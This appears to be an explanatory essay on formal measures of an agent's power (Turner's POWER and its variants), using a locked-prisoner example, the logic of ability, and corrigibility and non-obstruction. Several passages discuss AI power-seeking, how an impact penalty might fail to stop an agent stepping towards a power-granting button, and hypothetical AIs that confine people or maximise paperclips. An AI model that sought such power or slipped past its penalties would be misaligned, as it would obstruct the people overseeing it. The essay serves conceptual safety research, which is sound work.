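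In the first experiment, 38 people saw each picture briefly and had to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. Some pictures had changes that pushed networks towards the wrong label. For comparison, others had the same changes turned upside down, which had almost no effect on networks. People made more mistakes with the first kind, by about 4 to 9 percentage points (a 95% confidence interval).

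Some of that increase could have come from changes that hid important parts of the picture, so the researchers ran three more experiments with nearly 400 people each. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph and, with no time limit, picked the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Their choices leaned towards the version that networks rated as more cat-like. The confidence interval for this bias was 3 to 5 percentage points in one experiment and 5 to 7 in the other two.

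The same kind of change that reverses a network's answer therefore moves human choices by a few percentage points, even when the experiment makes small influences easy to detect. In normal conditions, people still identify a changed picture by its obvious content.

Other researchers doubt that people and networks share even this much. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović and colleagues re-examined an earlier experiment in which people seemed to guess how a network would label strange images. In one image, the network confidently labelled a fluorescent orange curve a volcano. Dujmović and colleagues offered people other labels that fitted the curve, such as lighter, missile and table lamp, to see whether they would still agree with the network. Veerabadran and colleagues summarise the result as weak agreement that depended on the choice of images and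 the design of the experiment. Their own experiments used much subtler changes to ordinary photographs, so the criticism doesn't directly apply to them.

These small effects don't prove that human vision is secure. Veerabadran and colleagues calculated their image changes from artificial networks, and changes calculated from a human brain might work much better. They describe researchers who took a step in that direction by training a network to match the responses of face-selective neurons in macaques, then using it to alter images. Both monkeys and people reacted as predicted, though the changes weren't subtle. Veerabadran and colleagues also mention a theoretical argument that any human or machine that makes some errors on noisy images will be vulnerable to adversarial images too.

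All of these findings concern mistaken labels and biased choices. They make it more believable that human decision-makers have undiscovered weak points, but they are very little evidence that a sequence of gestures could disable a roomful of people.

### Counting other people's mistakes as power

One possible repair is to use game theory, which studies agents that respond to one another. Stavrianos's *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a project Turner supervised, defines POWER for games with several players. Each player gets a random goal and knows the probabilities of the others' goals, then all players act at the same time. A strategy is a player's choice of action for each goal she might have.

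The definition takes everyone's strategies as given. Write σ for the full list of strategies. Player i's POWER is

$$\text{POWER}_i(\sigma)=\mathbb{E}_{R_i}\Big[\max_{a_i}\;\mathbb{E}\big[R_i(a_i,a_{-i})\big]\Big].$$

Here $R_i$ is the player's goal, $a_i$ is her action and $a_{-i}$ are the other players' actions. The inner average is over the actions the others might take under their strategies. As in the single-agent version, the player picks the best action for each goal, while the others keep the same strategies.

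Stavrianos proves that in a constant-sum game, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total c, the players' POWERs add up to at least c. The sum is exactly c only if the players are in a Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies.

The best payoff each player could get is at least as high as the payoff she actually gets. The actual payoffs add up to c, so these best payoffs add up to at least c. The two totals are equal only if no player could do better by changing strategy.

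Turner wrote in the comments that he had expected the total to stay constant and hadn't believed the theorem at first. Stavrianos gives the example of chess between two beginners, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. Either beginner could easily beat the other by playing optimally, so each has a POWER near 1 and the total is near 2, although their actual rewards add up to 0. He explains that the beginners' mistakes are "double-counted", because the player who makes one could have played better and the opponent could have exploited it.

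The prisoner and the guard are a more extreme example. Suppose she only wants to get out, he only wants to keep her in, and whoever succeeds gets a reward of 1. She picks one of the million gesture sequences at random, and he opens the door for only one of them.

| Player | POWER | Average reward in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner | 1 | 0.000001 |
| Guard | 1 | 0.999999 |
| Total | 2 | 1 |

The prisoner's POWER is 1 because the right sequence would certainly get her out. The guard's POWER is also 1 because he could refuse to open the door whatever she did. If he always refused, her POWER would be 0, so his quirk raises it by a full point, even though in practice it lowers his chance of keeping her in by one in a million.

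In a two-player game like this one, the addition is what Wang and colleagues call exploitability, which is how much more a best response to the actual opponent would get than the player could secure against a perfect opponent. A player's POWER is therefore what she could secure against a perfect opponent plus the exploitability of her actual one. The attacks on KataGo give a lower limit on its exploitability, since a better attack might exist.

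Stavrianos suggests that POWER becomes scarcer as agents get smarter. If you improve your strategy, your own POWER stays the same, but your opponents lose the POWER they had from being able to exploit your mistakes. Some of these losses would not change any results. If KataGo's developers had fixed the ring weakness in 2021, the POWER of its human opponents would have fallen, but they would have won just as many games, because none of them knew about the attack.

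One reader of the post objected that the definition requires you to find out what the other players will actually do, which is itself hard. The prisoner would have to work out how the guard would react to each of a million sequences, and she doesn't have time.

### Assuming that opponents are perfect

The extra POWER disappears if we assume that everyone else responds perfectly. A perfect guard who wants to keep the prisoner in never opens the door, so with the original ten final states, the prisoner's POWER falls from 0.91 to 0.50, which is what she gets on average in practice. A perfect firing squad would also be unaffected by twitches.

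Turner first considered an even harsher assumption, that everyone else does whatever is worst for your goal, but he said this "wasn't quite right". One problem is that most people aren't trying to stop you. If everyone were, a baker would refuse to sell you bread, and almost nobody would have much POWER.

A Nash equilibrium avoids this problem because the baker pursues his own goals, which include selling bread. But it leaves out real people's mistakes, and we often know about some of them. Suppose the guard falls asleep at two o'clock every night with the key within the prisoner's reach, and she has watched him do it for a month. A perfect guard would stay awake, so the equilibrium puts her POWER at 0.50, but she can leave tonight and expect 0.91. It would also leave out the advantage of a Go player who had practised the ring attack, although Pelrine won more than 90% of games with it.

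Assuming a Nash equilibrium also means assuming that the agent herself plays perfectly, because everyone in a Nash equilibrium plays a best response. If a beginner played a chess champion, her POWER would be the best result that perfect play could guarantee, even though in reality she would lose. In the keypad version, the prisoner's POWER is still 0.91 under this assumption, because a lock isn't a player with a strategy to improve.

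The guard who falls asleep and the guard who responds to a secret gesture both have a flaw that would let the prisoner out, but she knows how to use only the first.

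## Having a winning strategy and knowing which one it is

With either guard, the prisoner has a strategy that would get her out, but she knows which strategy it is only with the sleeping guard. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a person who doesn't know "can" get out. Computer scientists faced the same question when they tried to state what programs can achieve. Their work suggests a correction to POWER that handles missing information well, as at the keypad, but doesn't address limited reasoning, as with the guard whose brain is written out on paper for the prisoner.

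### Darts, cards and the word "can"

One simple theory is that you can do something if it is possible for you to do it, given certain facts about you and your surroundings. Philosophers state this in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. For example, you can ride a bicycle if you ride one in some possible world that matches ours in the relevant respects, such as your sense of balance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) calls this the modal analysis of ability. Optimal value rests on a similar idea, with policies in place of possible worlds.

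In 1975 the philosopher Anthony Kenny gave two counterexamples to the view that an agent has the ability to do something whenever it is possible for the agent to do it. In one, a hopeless darts player hits the bullseye once in his life. This shows that it was possible for him to hit it, but Kenny denied that he had the ability to.

In the other example, Kenny can pick out a card from a pack on request if it may be either red or black, since any card will do. He can't pick out a red card on request, or a black one. If ability is just possibility, there must be a possible world in which he picks a card that is red or black. The card in that world is one colour or the other, so he has the ability to pick a red card if it is red, and the ability to pick a black card if it is black. The theory therefore implies that he has at least one ability he doesn't have.

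Optimal value also overstates what an agent can do. Suppose 52 cards lie face down in a fixed order and you may turn over one. If your goal is a red card, 26 of the 52 choices achieve it, so the optimal probability of success is 1. It is also 1 if your goal is a black card. But you can't tell which cards are red and which are black, so your actual chance is 1/2 for either goal.

The modal analysis can answer the darts example fairly easily by dropping the principle that whatever you do, you are able to do, since some standard logics of possibility don't include it. But even the weakest of these logics includes the principle that the card example seems to refute. Mark Brown therefore proposed that an ability requires success across a set of possible worlds rather than in a single one. Whichever card you choose, it is red in some of the relevant worlds and black in others, but it is red or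 black in all of them.

Another approach is G. E. Moore's 1912 proposal that you can do something if you would do it if you tried. You would succeed if you tried to pick a card that was red or black, but you might not succeed if you tried to pick a red one, or if you tried to pick a black one. One counterexample to Moore's proposal is a good golfer who tries to make an easy putt and misses, yet presumably had the ability to make it. Romy Jaster's more recent version allows for such lapses by requiring success in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which you intend to succeed. The keypad prisoner fails this test because she gets out in only one situation in a million, whether we vary the code or what she types.

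Philosophers also distinguish general from specific abilities. A trained tennis player with no racket or court nearby has the general ability to serve. At the service line with a racket and a ball, she has the specific ability as well. POWER measures what an agent can do from a particular state, so it is closer to specific ability. But the keypad prisoner already has the opportunity to act, since the keypad is in front of her and her fingers work.

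Alfred Mele's distinction between simple and intentional ability fits her case better. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to do so in the simple sense, but had no control over the result. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people disagree about how much control an intentional ability requires, and Matthew Mandelkern has recently questioned whether "able" has the intentional sense at all.

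### A safe and its combination

*Ability and possibility* (Schwarz, 2020) discusses a case almost identical to the keypad cell. Maisy wants to open a safe but doesn't know that the combination is 448-961-5237. She can dial that number, and dialling it would open the safe, yet most people would say she can't open the safe.

Schwarz thinks that "can" is ambiguous. Maisy can open the safe "effectively", because some decision available to her would open it, but not "transparently", which also requires her to know which decision that is. Roughly, you can do something transparently if you can do it simply by deciding to. This distinction resolves the problem with Kenny's examples, because you can transparently pick a card that is red or black even if you can't transparently pick a red one and can't transparently pick a black one.

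David Lewis had drawn a similar distinction. According to Schwarz's blog post *Lewis's Nihil Obstat*, Lewis held that a person is able to do something when some basic action would amount to doing it and there is no obstacle to performing that action. Lewis added that we sometimes also require the person to know which basic action that is, and he too used a safe as his example.

Optimal value measures effective ability. We can judge whether that is the ability we care about by looking at what we use the word for. Suppose that opening the safe would prevent a tragedy. Telling Maisy to dial 448-961-5237 would help, but telling her to open the safe would not, and nobody would blame her for failing. Schwarz argues that transparent ability matters because it determines what we can reasonably ask of people. He admits that the longer he thinks about sentences such as "Maisy can open the safe", the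 more inclined he is to call them true. The purpose of a measure therefore seems a better basis for choosing it than intuitions about the word.

### What it means to have a strategy

*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) develops a logic, ATL, for systems whose parts respond to one another, such as several processors that share a memory. Its central expression, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ, means that the group of agents A has a strategy that makes φ true whatever everyone else does. You can picture a game in which one player makes all the group's choices and an opponent makes all the others. The group has such a strategy if the first player can always make φ true.

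Suppose engineers want to ensure that one processor never gets permanently blocked from the memory. An older logic let them state that it could always get access if all the processors cooperated. In ATL, they can state that it can get access whatever the others do.

In the keypad version of the locked cell, only the prisoner makes choices, so "The prisoner has a strategy to get out" means that some sequence of key presses opens the door, which is true. In the guard version, whether she has a strategy depends on how we model the guard. If he is a player who may do anything, he could refuse to open the door, so she has no strategy. If his responses are part of the environment, as they are from here on, she has one. Under ATL, as under POWER, she counts as able to get out even if she could only find the right sequence by luck.

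The basic version of ATL assumes that every player knows the complete state of the system. Alur and colleagues also consider players who can observe only part of it. A player's strategy may then depend only on what that player has observed so far.

Logicians call such strategies uniform. As *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (2023) puts it, a strategy must prescribe the same choice in situations that the agent can't tell apart. In symbols, if $q\sim q'$ means that the agent can't distinguish state $q$ from state $q'$, then a uniform strategy $s$ must satisfy

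$$q\sim q' \;\Rightarrow\; s(q)=s(q').$$

To apply this to the keypad, we give the model a million starting states, one for each code, that all look the same to the prisoner. A strategy that enters 000000 when the code is 000000, and 000001 when it is 000001, isn't uniform, because it depends on the code, which she can't observe. A uniform strategy has to enter the same code in all million states, so it opens the door in exactly one of them.

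This restriction isn't enough by itself. If the code is 271828, "Enter 271828, whatever the code is" is a uniform strategy that would get the prisoner out. We also have to specify from which states a strategy must succeed. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) calls an ability "objective" if a strategy works from the actual state, and "subjective" if it works from every state the agent considers possible. The prisoner has the objective ability to get out but not the subjective one. In poker or bridge, likewise, the challenge is to find a strategy that wins against every hand the opponents might hold. *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* (2018) uses "strongly uniform" for a strategy that has to work from all the starting states its users can't tell apart.

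### Knowing that and knowing which

An agent can also know that it has a winning strategy without knowing which one it is. *Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic* (2019) uses the traditional Latin names for this contrast. Ability *de dicto* requires agents only to know that a winning strategy exists, while ability *de re* requires a particular strategy that they know will win.

The table applies these definitions to four prisoners. One of them suspects that her keypad is a dummy, though it is real.

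| Prisoner | Does some uniform strategy get her out? | Does she know that some strategy would? | Is there a strategy that she knows would? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has read the code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Knows the keypad works, but not the code | Yes | Yes | No |
| Suspects the keypad is a dummy | Yes | No | No |
| Is behind a welded door | No | No | No |

POWER is 0.91 for the first three, and only the last column distinguishes the prisoner who can reliably walk out from those who would have to guess.

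Logics of agency known as stit (short for "sees to it that") make a similar distinction. *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022) calls the simple power to bring something about "causal ability" and describes two proposals for ability that involves knowledge. On Horty and Pacuit's proposal, you must perform a type of action that you know guarantees the result. On Broersen's, it is enough that you could be in a situation where you know you are bringing it about.

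A case from Schwarz suggests that Broersen's condition is too weak. Imagine a brain scanner gives Maisy a signal as soon as she intends to dial the right combination. If she happened to form that intention, she would know she was about to open the safe. But she doesn't know the combination, and Schwarz thinks she still can't open the safe.

*A Logic of Knowing How* (2015) treats knowing how to do something as having a plan that always achieves the goal from a given kind of starting point. By this definition, a cook can know how to make a dish even when he knows the ingredients aren't available. This is closer to general ability, so to measure power in a particular state, we would also have to check that the ingredients are there.

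### Replacing certainty with probability

If we count only strategies the prisoner knows will work, we can understate what she can do. Suppose she has narrowed the code down to two possibilities. She still has no strategy that she knows will work, so by this standard she is as unable to get out as someone facing a million possible codes, even though her chance of getting out is now 1/2.

Probabilistic versions of ATL avoid this problem. *Natural Strategic Ability in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2024) describes logics for stating that a group can ensure its probability of success meets some threshold. The paper relates its own version to partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). These are MDPs in which the agent's observations may not reveal the full state, so its policy can depend only on what it has observed.

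We can use the same idea to correct POWER. Let b(c) be the prisoner's probability that the code is c, and let $V^{\pi}_R(c)$ be the value of policy π for goal R when the code is c. Her Bayes-optimal value is the best expected value that a uniform policy achieves:

$$\max_{\pi\ \text{uniform}}\;\sum_c b(c)\,V^{\pi}_R(c).$$

POWER instead uses the optimal value for the actual code. Averaged over codes, that is

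$$\sum_c b(c)\,\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}_R(c).$$

In the second formula, the maximum comes inside the sum, so the prisoner gets a separate best policy for each code, whereas the first formula requires one policy for all of them. The corrected measure still chooses a separate policy for each goal, which is reasonable because she knows her goal.

If all codes are equally likely, each has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, so the corrected measure gives her 0.5000004, which is what she gets on average in practice. If she has narrowed the code down to two possibilities, she gets the average of 0.50 and 0.91, or about 0.70. If four worn keys show her which four digits the code uses, 1,560 codes remain, and her power rises only to about 0.5003.

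This also fixes several of the other faults. Locking someone in the keypad cell now reduces her power from 0.91 to 0.50. Finding the code on a slip of paper raises it back to 0.91, and if she thinks a slip might be under the mattress, the best policy is to look there before typing anything. It no longer matters whether the code was set last week or will be set after she types her guess. She also now prefers the village with eight places to settle, worth 0.89, to the keypad cell.

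The measure depends on whose probabilities we use. Schwarz imagines Dotty, who is in a room with one unlocked door but wrongly believes it is locked. By her own probabilities, she has almost no chance of leaving. But Schwarz thinks she plainly can leave, since she only has to open the door. We could instead use the probabilities of an observer who knows the door is unlocked. But then an observer who knew the keypad code would credit the prisoner with a policy that enters it.

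Schwarz proposes asking whether the person would know what to do on the assumption that it can be done. Dotty would know how to leave if somebody told her that she could, but the prisoner still wouldn't know the code. In a variation, Dotty's room has three doors, one of which is unlocked, and trying a wrong door locks the right one. Even if she were told that she could leave, she wouldn't know which door to try, so she could get out only by luck.

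### When the prisoner has all the facts

None of this helps in the guard version, because the prisoner's wiring diagram already determines which gestures will make the guard open the door.

Suppose there are a million possible guards, each of whom opens the door for a different sequence of gestures. Their brains differ, so their wiring diagrams do too. With the keypad, the million possible situations look the same to the prisoner, so a uniform strategy has to do the same thing in all of them. Here, she can tell the situations apart by their diagrams, so a uniform strategy can prescribe the right gestures for each diagram and get her out every time.

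Probabilities don't help either. If the diagram implies that a certain sequence opens the door, it does so in every situation that fits the diagram. Anyone certain of the diagram must therefore give a probability of 1 to that sequence opening the door, or break the rules of probability. Her Bayes-optimal value is 0.91.

| Prisoner | POWER | Best uniform policy | Average result in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
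| Keypad, any code possible | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Keypad, two codes left | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Guard, no wiring diagram | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Guard, with wiring diagram | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

The corrected measure gives her the same score whether she has the diagram or the answer itself. If a fellow prisoner slipped her a note with the right gestures on it, her average result would rise from 0.50 to 0.91, but her score would stay the same because she could already have deduced the gestures from the diagram. The correction removed this fault in the keypad example but not here.

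Even requiring her to know which strategy works doesn't rule this out. In these logics, an agent knows something if it is true in every state she can't tell apart from the actual one. Anything that follows from what she knows is also true in all those states, so she automatically knows it too. Philosophers call this logical omniscience, and no real person or computer has it.

Schwarz gives a similar example. Cyril can say any ten digits in any order, but he doesn't know the first ten digits of π, so in the transparent sense he can't recite them. Schwarz says that Cyril, like Maisy, lacks information. But π has the same digits in every possible world, so a set of possible worlds can't represent what Cyril is missing. Unlike Maisy, he could also calculate the answer, given enough time and a suitable method. Schwarz accounts for the case by allowing that you can believe one description of an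 act and not another, even when both are true in exactly the same worlds. This explains why we say that Cyril can't recite the digits, but it doesn't give a number to use in a measure of power.

Factoring makes the gap clearer. Suppose the keypad displays 8,633, the product of two primes, and opens if the prisoner enters the smaller one. With pencil and paper, she could find 89 in a few minutes. Now suppose it displays a product of two primes that is about 600 digits long. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on numbers of this size being impractical to factor. In both cases, the displayed number contains all the information she needs. "Enter the smaller prime factor of the number on the screen" is a uniform strategy that works for every number the keypad could display. She can put the strategy into words and be sure that it would work, but she can't carry it out with the long number.

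The ring attack on KataGo is a real example. Go players could download the program, and a perfect reasoner could have deduced the attack from a copy. Correcting for missing information would therefore not lower the chance of winning that optimal value assigns to a weak player who had downloaded KataGo.

Dima and Jamroga (2023), in *Computationally Feasible Strategies*, note that theorists usually define a strategy as a function from what has happened so far to the agent's next choice. They say this definition may suit agents with unlimited time and reasoning power but is a poor model of human behaviour. A function pairs inputs with outputs, so one that pairs every wiring diagram with the right gestures exists whether or not anybody can calculate it. Berthon and colleagues add that artificial agents with limited memory or computing power can't use such strategies either.

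Hidden information can make strategies harder to reason about. Alur and colleagues show that when players see everything, the time needed to check whether a group has a strategy grows only in proportion to the size of the model and of the statement being checked. When a single player sees only part of the state, it can grow exponentially. For cooperating players who each see only part, no algorithm can answer the question for every model. Berthon and colleagues cite a similar result for POMDPs: if policies may use unlimited memory, no algorithm can always find the one most likely to reach a goal. Discounting makes it possible to approximate the best policy, because rewards in the distant future hardly count, but the approximation can still take far too long to calculate. A measure that assumes the best uniform policy may therefore credit an agent with solving a harder problem than it would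 face if it could see everything.

We could treat the guard like a keypad and give each of the million sequences an equal probability, even though the diagram determines which one works. This would give the right answer of 0.50 if the prisoner had no time to study the diagram. But suppose she had time to work out the guard's response to three of the sequences. She could check those three and, if none worked, guess from the rest, so her chance would be four in a million. With a fast enough computer she could check them all, and it would be 1. To choose the right probabilities, we would have to know how much she can work out before the guard walks away, which depends on her and her tools as well as on what she has observed.

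## Measuring what the agent's own decision process achieves

A measure that gives the right answer for the guard has to depend on how the prisoner thinks as well as on what she has observed. Turner proposed one in the talk he gave as TurnTrout. He would measure how well the prisoner herself would achieve many goals from her current position, rather than how well the best policies would achieve them.

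He pictured the agent as an algorithm, A. It takes in a goal R and a history h of everything the agent has observed so far, and it returns the policy the agent would follow. As with POWER, we then average over goals:

$$\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\Big[V_R^{A(h,R)}(s,\gamma)\Big]$$

Here $V_R^{A(h,R)}(s,\gamma)$ is how well the policy that A returns for goal R achieves R. A person facing a firing squad would not come up with the right twitches for any goal, so the twitches no longer add anything to the measure. Turner said that policies that rely on such twitches are not "cognitively accessible".

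In a written version of the idea, Turner gives A a complete description of the environment instead of a history. This works for the prisoner who has the wiring diagram of the guard's brain, but not for the prisoner at the keypad, because a complete description of the keypad includes the code.

The appendix in which Turner and colleagues discuss the lottery ticket contains a matching definition. It uses a policy function, pol, which takes a goal and a discount rate and returns the policy that this particular agent would follow. Informally, these are the best policies the agent "knows about". The new measure is

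$$\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\Big[V_R^{\text{pol}(R,\gamma)}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\Big].$$

This formula differs from the one for POWER only in that it uses the value of the policy the agent would follow instead of the optimal value. If pol returns an optimal policy for every goal and discount rate, the two formulas give the same number. Otherwise $\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}$ can only be lower, because no policy has a value above the optimal value.

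Turner and colleagues apply the definition to their environment with five final states, A to E, two of which the agent will almost certainly never find. With uniform rewards and a very patient agent, the values at the start are:

| What the agent knows | POWER | $\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random whatever its goal | 5/6 | 1/2 |
| How to reach A, B and E | 5/6 | 3/4 |
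| How to reach all five | 5/6 | 5/6 |

The agent gains power here by learning, without moving. The new measure also fixes the reversed ranking, because an agent that knows only about A, B and E has more $\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}$ in the left state than in the right one.

POWER changes smoothly with the discount rate γ, but $\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}$ can jump, because an agent might follow very different policies at two almost identical discount rates. It may not approach any limit as γ approaches 1, so Turner and colleagues define its value at γ = 1 separately, as the agent's average reward per step.

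For a nearly optimal agent, the correction makes little difference. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* proves that if pol is within ε of optimal for every goal, POWER exceeds $\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}$ by at most ε. The keypad prisoner is far from optimal. If her goal is worth 1 in one place outside and 0 everywhere else, the best policy achieves almost 1, but she can expect only about a millionth.

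### The locked cell again

To apply the new measure to the keypad cell, we need to know what the prisoner would do for each goal. Suppose she would type a code at random and, if the door opened, go to whichever of the ten places had the highest reward. If p is her chance of getting out, then

$$\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}=(1-p)\cdot\tfrac12+p\cdot\tfrac{10}{11}=\tfrac12+\tfrac{9}{22}\,p.$$

With p = 1/1,000,000, this is 0.5000004, which is what she gets on average in practice.

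The same formula applies to the guard example. Suppose the prisoner has the wiring diagram and enough time to work out the guard's response to k of the million sequences. If she finds a sequence that works, she uses it. Otherwise she guesses from the rest, so p = (k+1)/1,000,000. With no time to calculate, her power is 0.5000004. If she can check half the sequences, it is 0.70, and if a fast computer checks them all, it is 0.91. We no longer have to pretend that the diagram leaves the answer open, as we did when we gave each sequence an equal probability.

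The table compares the three measures. The measure in the middle column corrects for missing information but assumes that the prisoner makes perfect use of what she has observed.

| Situation | POWER | Best uniform policy | $\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Keypad, code unknown | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Keypad, code found on a slip of paper | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
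| Guard, with a diagram but no time | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Guard, with a diagram and a fast computer | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Guard, with a note giving the gestures | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Welded door | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both the new measure and the correction for missing information fall when someone locks the prisoner in the keypad cell and rise when she finds the code. Only the new measure rises when a fellow prisoner slips her the note with the right gestures.

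The measure also distinguishes the two factoring problems. With the four-digit number, the prisoner would find the factor and leave, so her power is 0.91. With the 600-digit number, pol has to return what she would actually type, which would be a guess.

The measure also gives a better answer to Rob Miles's question about when an agent in a box gains power. Suppose the slip of paper is under the mattress. If the prisoner is going to search the cell tonight, the policy that pol returns includes the search, so a patient prisoner's power is 0.91 before she looks. If it would never occur to her to look, her power is 0.50 until someone gives her a hint.

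Turner thought this way of measuring power also made sense of the concept in a universe where everyone has only one course of action. If the prisoner is certain to type 314159, then in a sense she could never have done anything else, but we can still treat her as running an algorithm and work out what that algorithm would have done with other goals.

### Lucky habits and unused abilities

$\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}$ depends on what the agent would do, so lucky or unlucky habits can change it. Suppose the prisoner would always try her own birthday first, and the code happens to be her birthday. Her $\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}$ is 0.91, although she knows no more about the code than anyone else. This is a milder version of the original problem, because the measure credits her only with the guess she would actually make, not with all million. We can remove it by averaging over all the codes she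 considers possible, which accounts for what she hasn't observed and brings her back to 0.5000004. $\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}$ already accounts for what she can't work out.

Schwarz's example of Dotty, who wrongly believes her unlocked door is locked, is harder to deal with. If she wouldn't try the handle whatever her goal, her $\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}$ is the same as if the door were welded shut, which conflicts with Schwarz's view that she can leave. Similarly, someone who eats the candy out of habit, whatever she wants, scores only 1/2 at the start of the candy graph, though most people would say she can wait for the chocolate.

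The new measure resembles Moore's proposal that you can do something if you would do it if you tried. For each goal, we suppose that the agent has that goal and see how well she achieves it. Both Moore's proposal and this measure have trouble with people who wouldn't try properly.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the measure is for. To predict who will end up in control of something, we need to know what people would do, and Dotty would stay where she is. To find out how much a single remark could help her, we should also calculate what she would achieve after someone told her that the door was open. Her power then rises from 0.50 to 0.91.

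### Separating an agent from its goal

Applying pol to different goals only makes sense if we can change an agent's goal without changing the rest of the agent. Daniel Filan questioned this at the talk. He agreed that a learning algorithm, such as one that trains a game-playing program, is a function of a goal and a history. But most of the agents we deal with are the results of such algorithms. A program that has finished training on an Atari game simply plays the game. Its neural network might contain a goal that you could change by altering a few numbers, but Filan said that this wasn't obvious.

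Turner replied that the split may not be literally true of a person but is still a useful abstraction for understanding what people mean by power. He agreed that this would be a problem for anyone who wanted to find the algorithm inside a real agent and give it new goals. He regarded the measure as a conceptual tool for now, and he thought many agents could be split this way.

Different ways of splitting the Atari program give very different numbers. If pol includes the training, we imagine training the program again from scratch for each new goal, and its power includes everything it could learn in millions of practice games. We could instead take pol to be the finished network, which plays the same way whatever the goal, so with independent uniform rewards its score is 1/2 in every state. A finished network that had taken control of a power station would then have the same $\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}$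 as one that did nothing.

A language model that takes its task from a written instruction fits the split better, because someone can change the instruction without changing the network. People fit it fairly well for small goals, since we could offer the prisoner a prize for reaching a particular place and see what she does. But we can't easily give a devoted parent the goal of harming her children, and a person's goals also influence what she knows. A prisoner who had always wanted to escape might have spent years learning about locks. To measure her power today, it seems best to keep her knowledge as it is and change only what she wants from now on. Even then, we have to infer what she would do with other goals, because we only see what she does with the ones she has.

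### Deciding what an agent can find

Ben Pace's question about which solutions an agent can find also applies to the algorithm. He thought a lot depended on attainability. He was also thinking of AI systems that might at some point realise they could take more control of the world.

Turner first suggested imagining an algorithm about as intelligent as a human and giving it many different reward functions. He mentioned the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's performance over a very wide range of environments and gives simpler environments more weight. When Pace asked again, Turner suggested limiting the history we give the algorithm, so that it doesn't have unlimited data, and making it stop searching after a certain time.

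In the locked cell, the first constraint matters at the keypad and the second matters with the guard. In the guard's case, stopping the search after k sequences gives the formula above. But the formula assumes that the prisoner checks sequences one by one in no particular order. A prisoner who understood brains might see from the diagram which sequences were worth checking and find the right one on her fourth attempt. With the same time limit, she could have a power of 0.91 when another prisoner has 0.50.

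A level of general intelligence doesn't settle this either. Two people could perform equally well on average over all environments but differently in this cell, because one is good with locks and the other with people. To calculate $\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}$, we need a model of this particular prisoner. Alternatively, we could count only some policies, such as simple ones, or use a statistical model of how people choose. Turner's definition leaves the choice of pol open.

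A reader of TurnTrout's talk raised a further difficulty, about agents that measure their own power. Attainable utility preservation penalises an agent for changing its ability to pursue random goals. In the version the reader described, the penalty for an action depends on how well a perfect maximiser would do if it took the agent's place afterwards. If we replace the maximiser with the agent itself, the definition seems circular, because what the agent would do later depends on its penalties, and those penalties depend on what it would do later.

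The reader suggested measuring how well the agent *expects* it would do. If a button gave unlimited power to whoever pressed it, an agent that decided to step towards the button would expect to take more steps, so it would give the first step a large penalty. But if the first step was also on the way to the agent's assigned task, the agent might expect the penalty to stop it before it reached the button, and the first step would look almost harmless.

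### Comparing life with and without an AI

Turner also used the policy function to measure how an AI system affects people's power. AI safety researchers often want AI systems to be corrigible, which Turner takes to mean that the system lets people correct it and doesn't manipulate them. He argued that people want corrigibility so that the AI doesn't get in their way, a property he called non-obstruction.

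Let S be a set of goals that people might have. The AI follows a fixed policy, $\pi_{AI}$. For each goal P in S, pol(P) is the policy that the human would follow if she had that goal. The AI is non-obstructive with respect to S if, for every P in S,

$$V_P^{\text{pol}(P)}(\text{on}\mid\pi_{AI})\;\ge\;V_P^{\text{pol}(P)}(\text{off}\mid\pi_{AI}).$$

The left side is how well she would achieve P if she switched the AI on, and the right side is how well she would achieve it if she left the AI off. Turner illustrates the definition with a small game:

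```
start ──> off ──> donuts or dogs              (the human chooses)
  │
  └────> on ───> pancakes, donuts or dogs    (the AI chooses)
```

Suppose the AI always chooses pancakes. This helps a human who likes pancakes best, since she can't get them by herself. But for a human who values dogs at 1 and pancakes at 0, switching the AI on lowers the value she achieves from 1 to 0. An AI that always chose donuts would obstruct people who prefer dogs, and vice versa.

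In this game, any AI that makes a fixed choice will obstruct somebody, because its policy can't depend on a goal it doesn't know. The human's policy does depend on her goal, so an AI can avoid obstructing a wide range of goals by leaving the important decisions to her. Turner's example is an AI that gives people a lot of money and then shuts itself off.

If an AI is non-obstructive for every goal in S, it can't lower the human's average ability over those goals, however we weight them. But an AI could raise the average and still be obstructive, by helping with ninety-nine goals and making the hundredth impossible.

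Turner thinks this kind of analysis obviously has to account for human cognitive abilities, which are represented through pol. If pol returned optimal policies, an AI that locked everyone in rooms with keypad locks would count as almost perfectly non-obstructive. With a realistic pol, the same AI obstructs nearly every goal that involves going outside.

The same AI can obstruct one group of people and not another. Turner gives the example of a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He argues that if people were far more intelligent than they are, switching it on might not matter much, because they could stop it from interfering.

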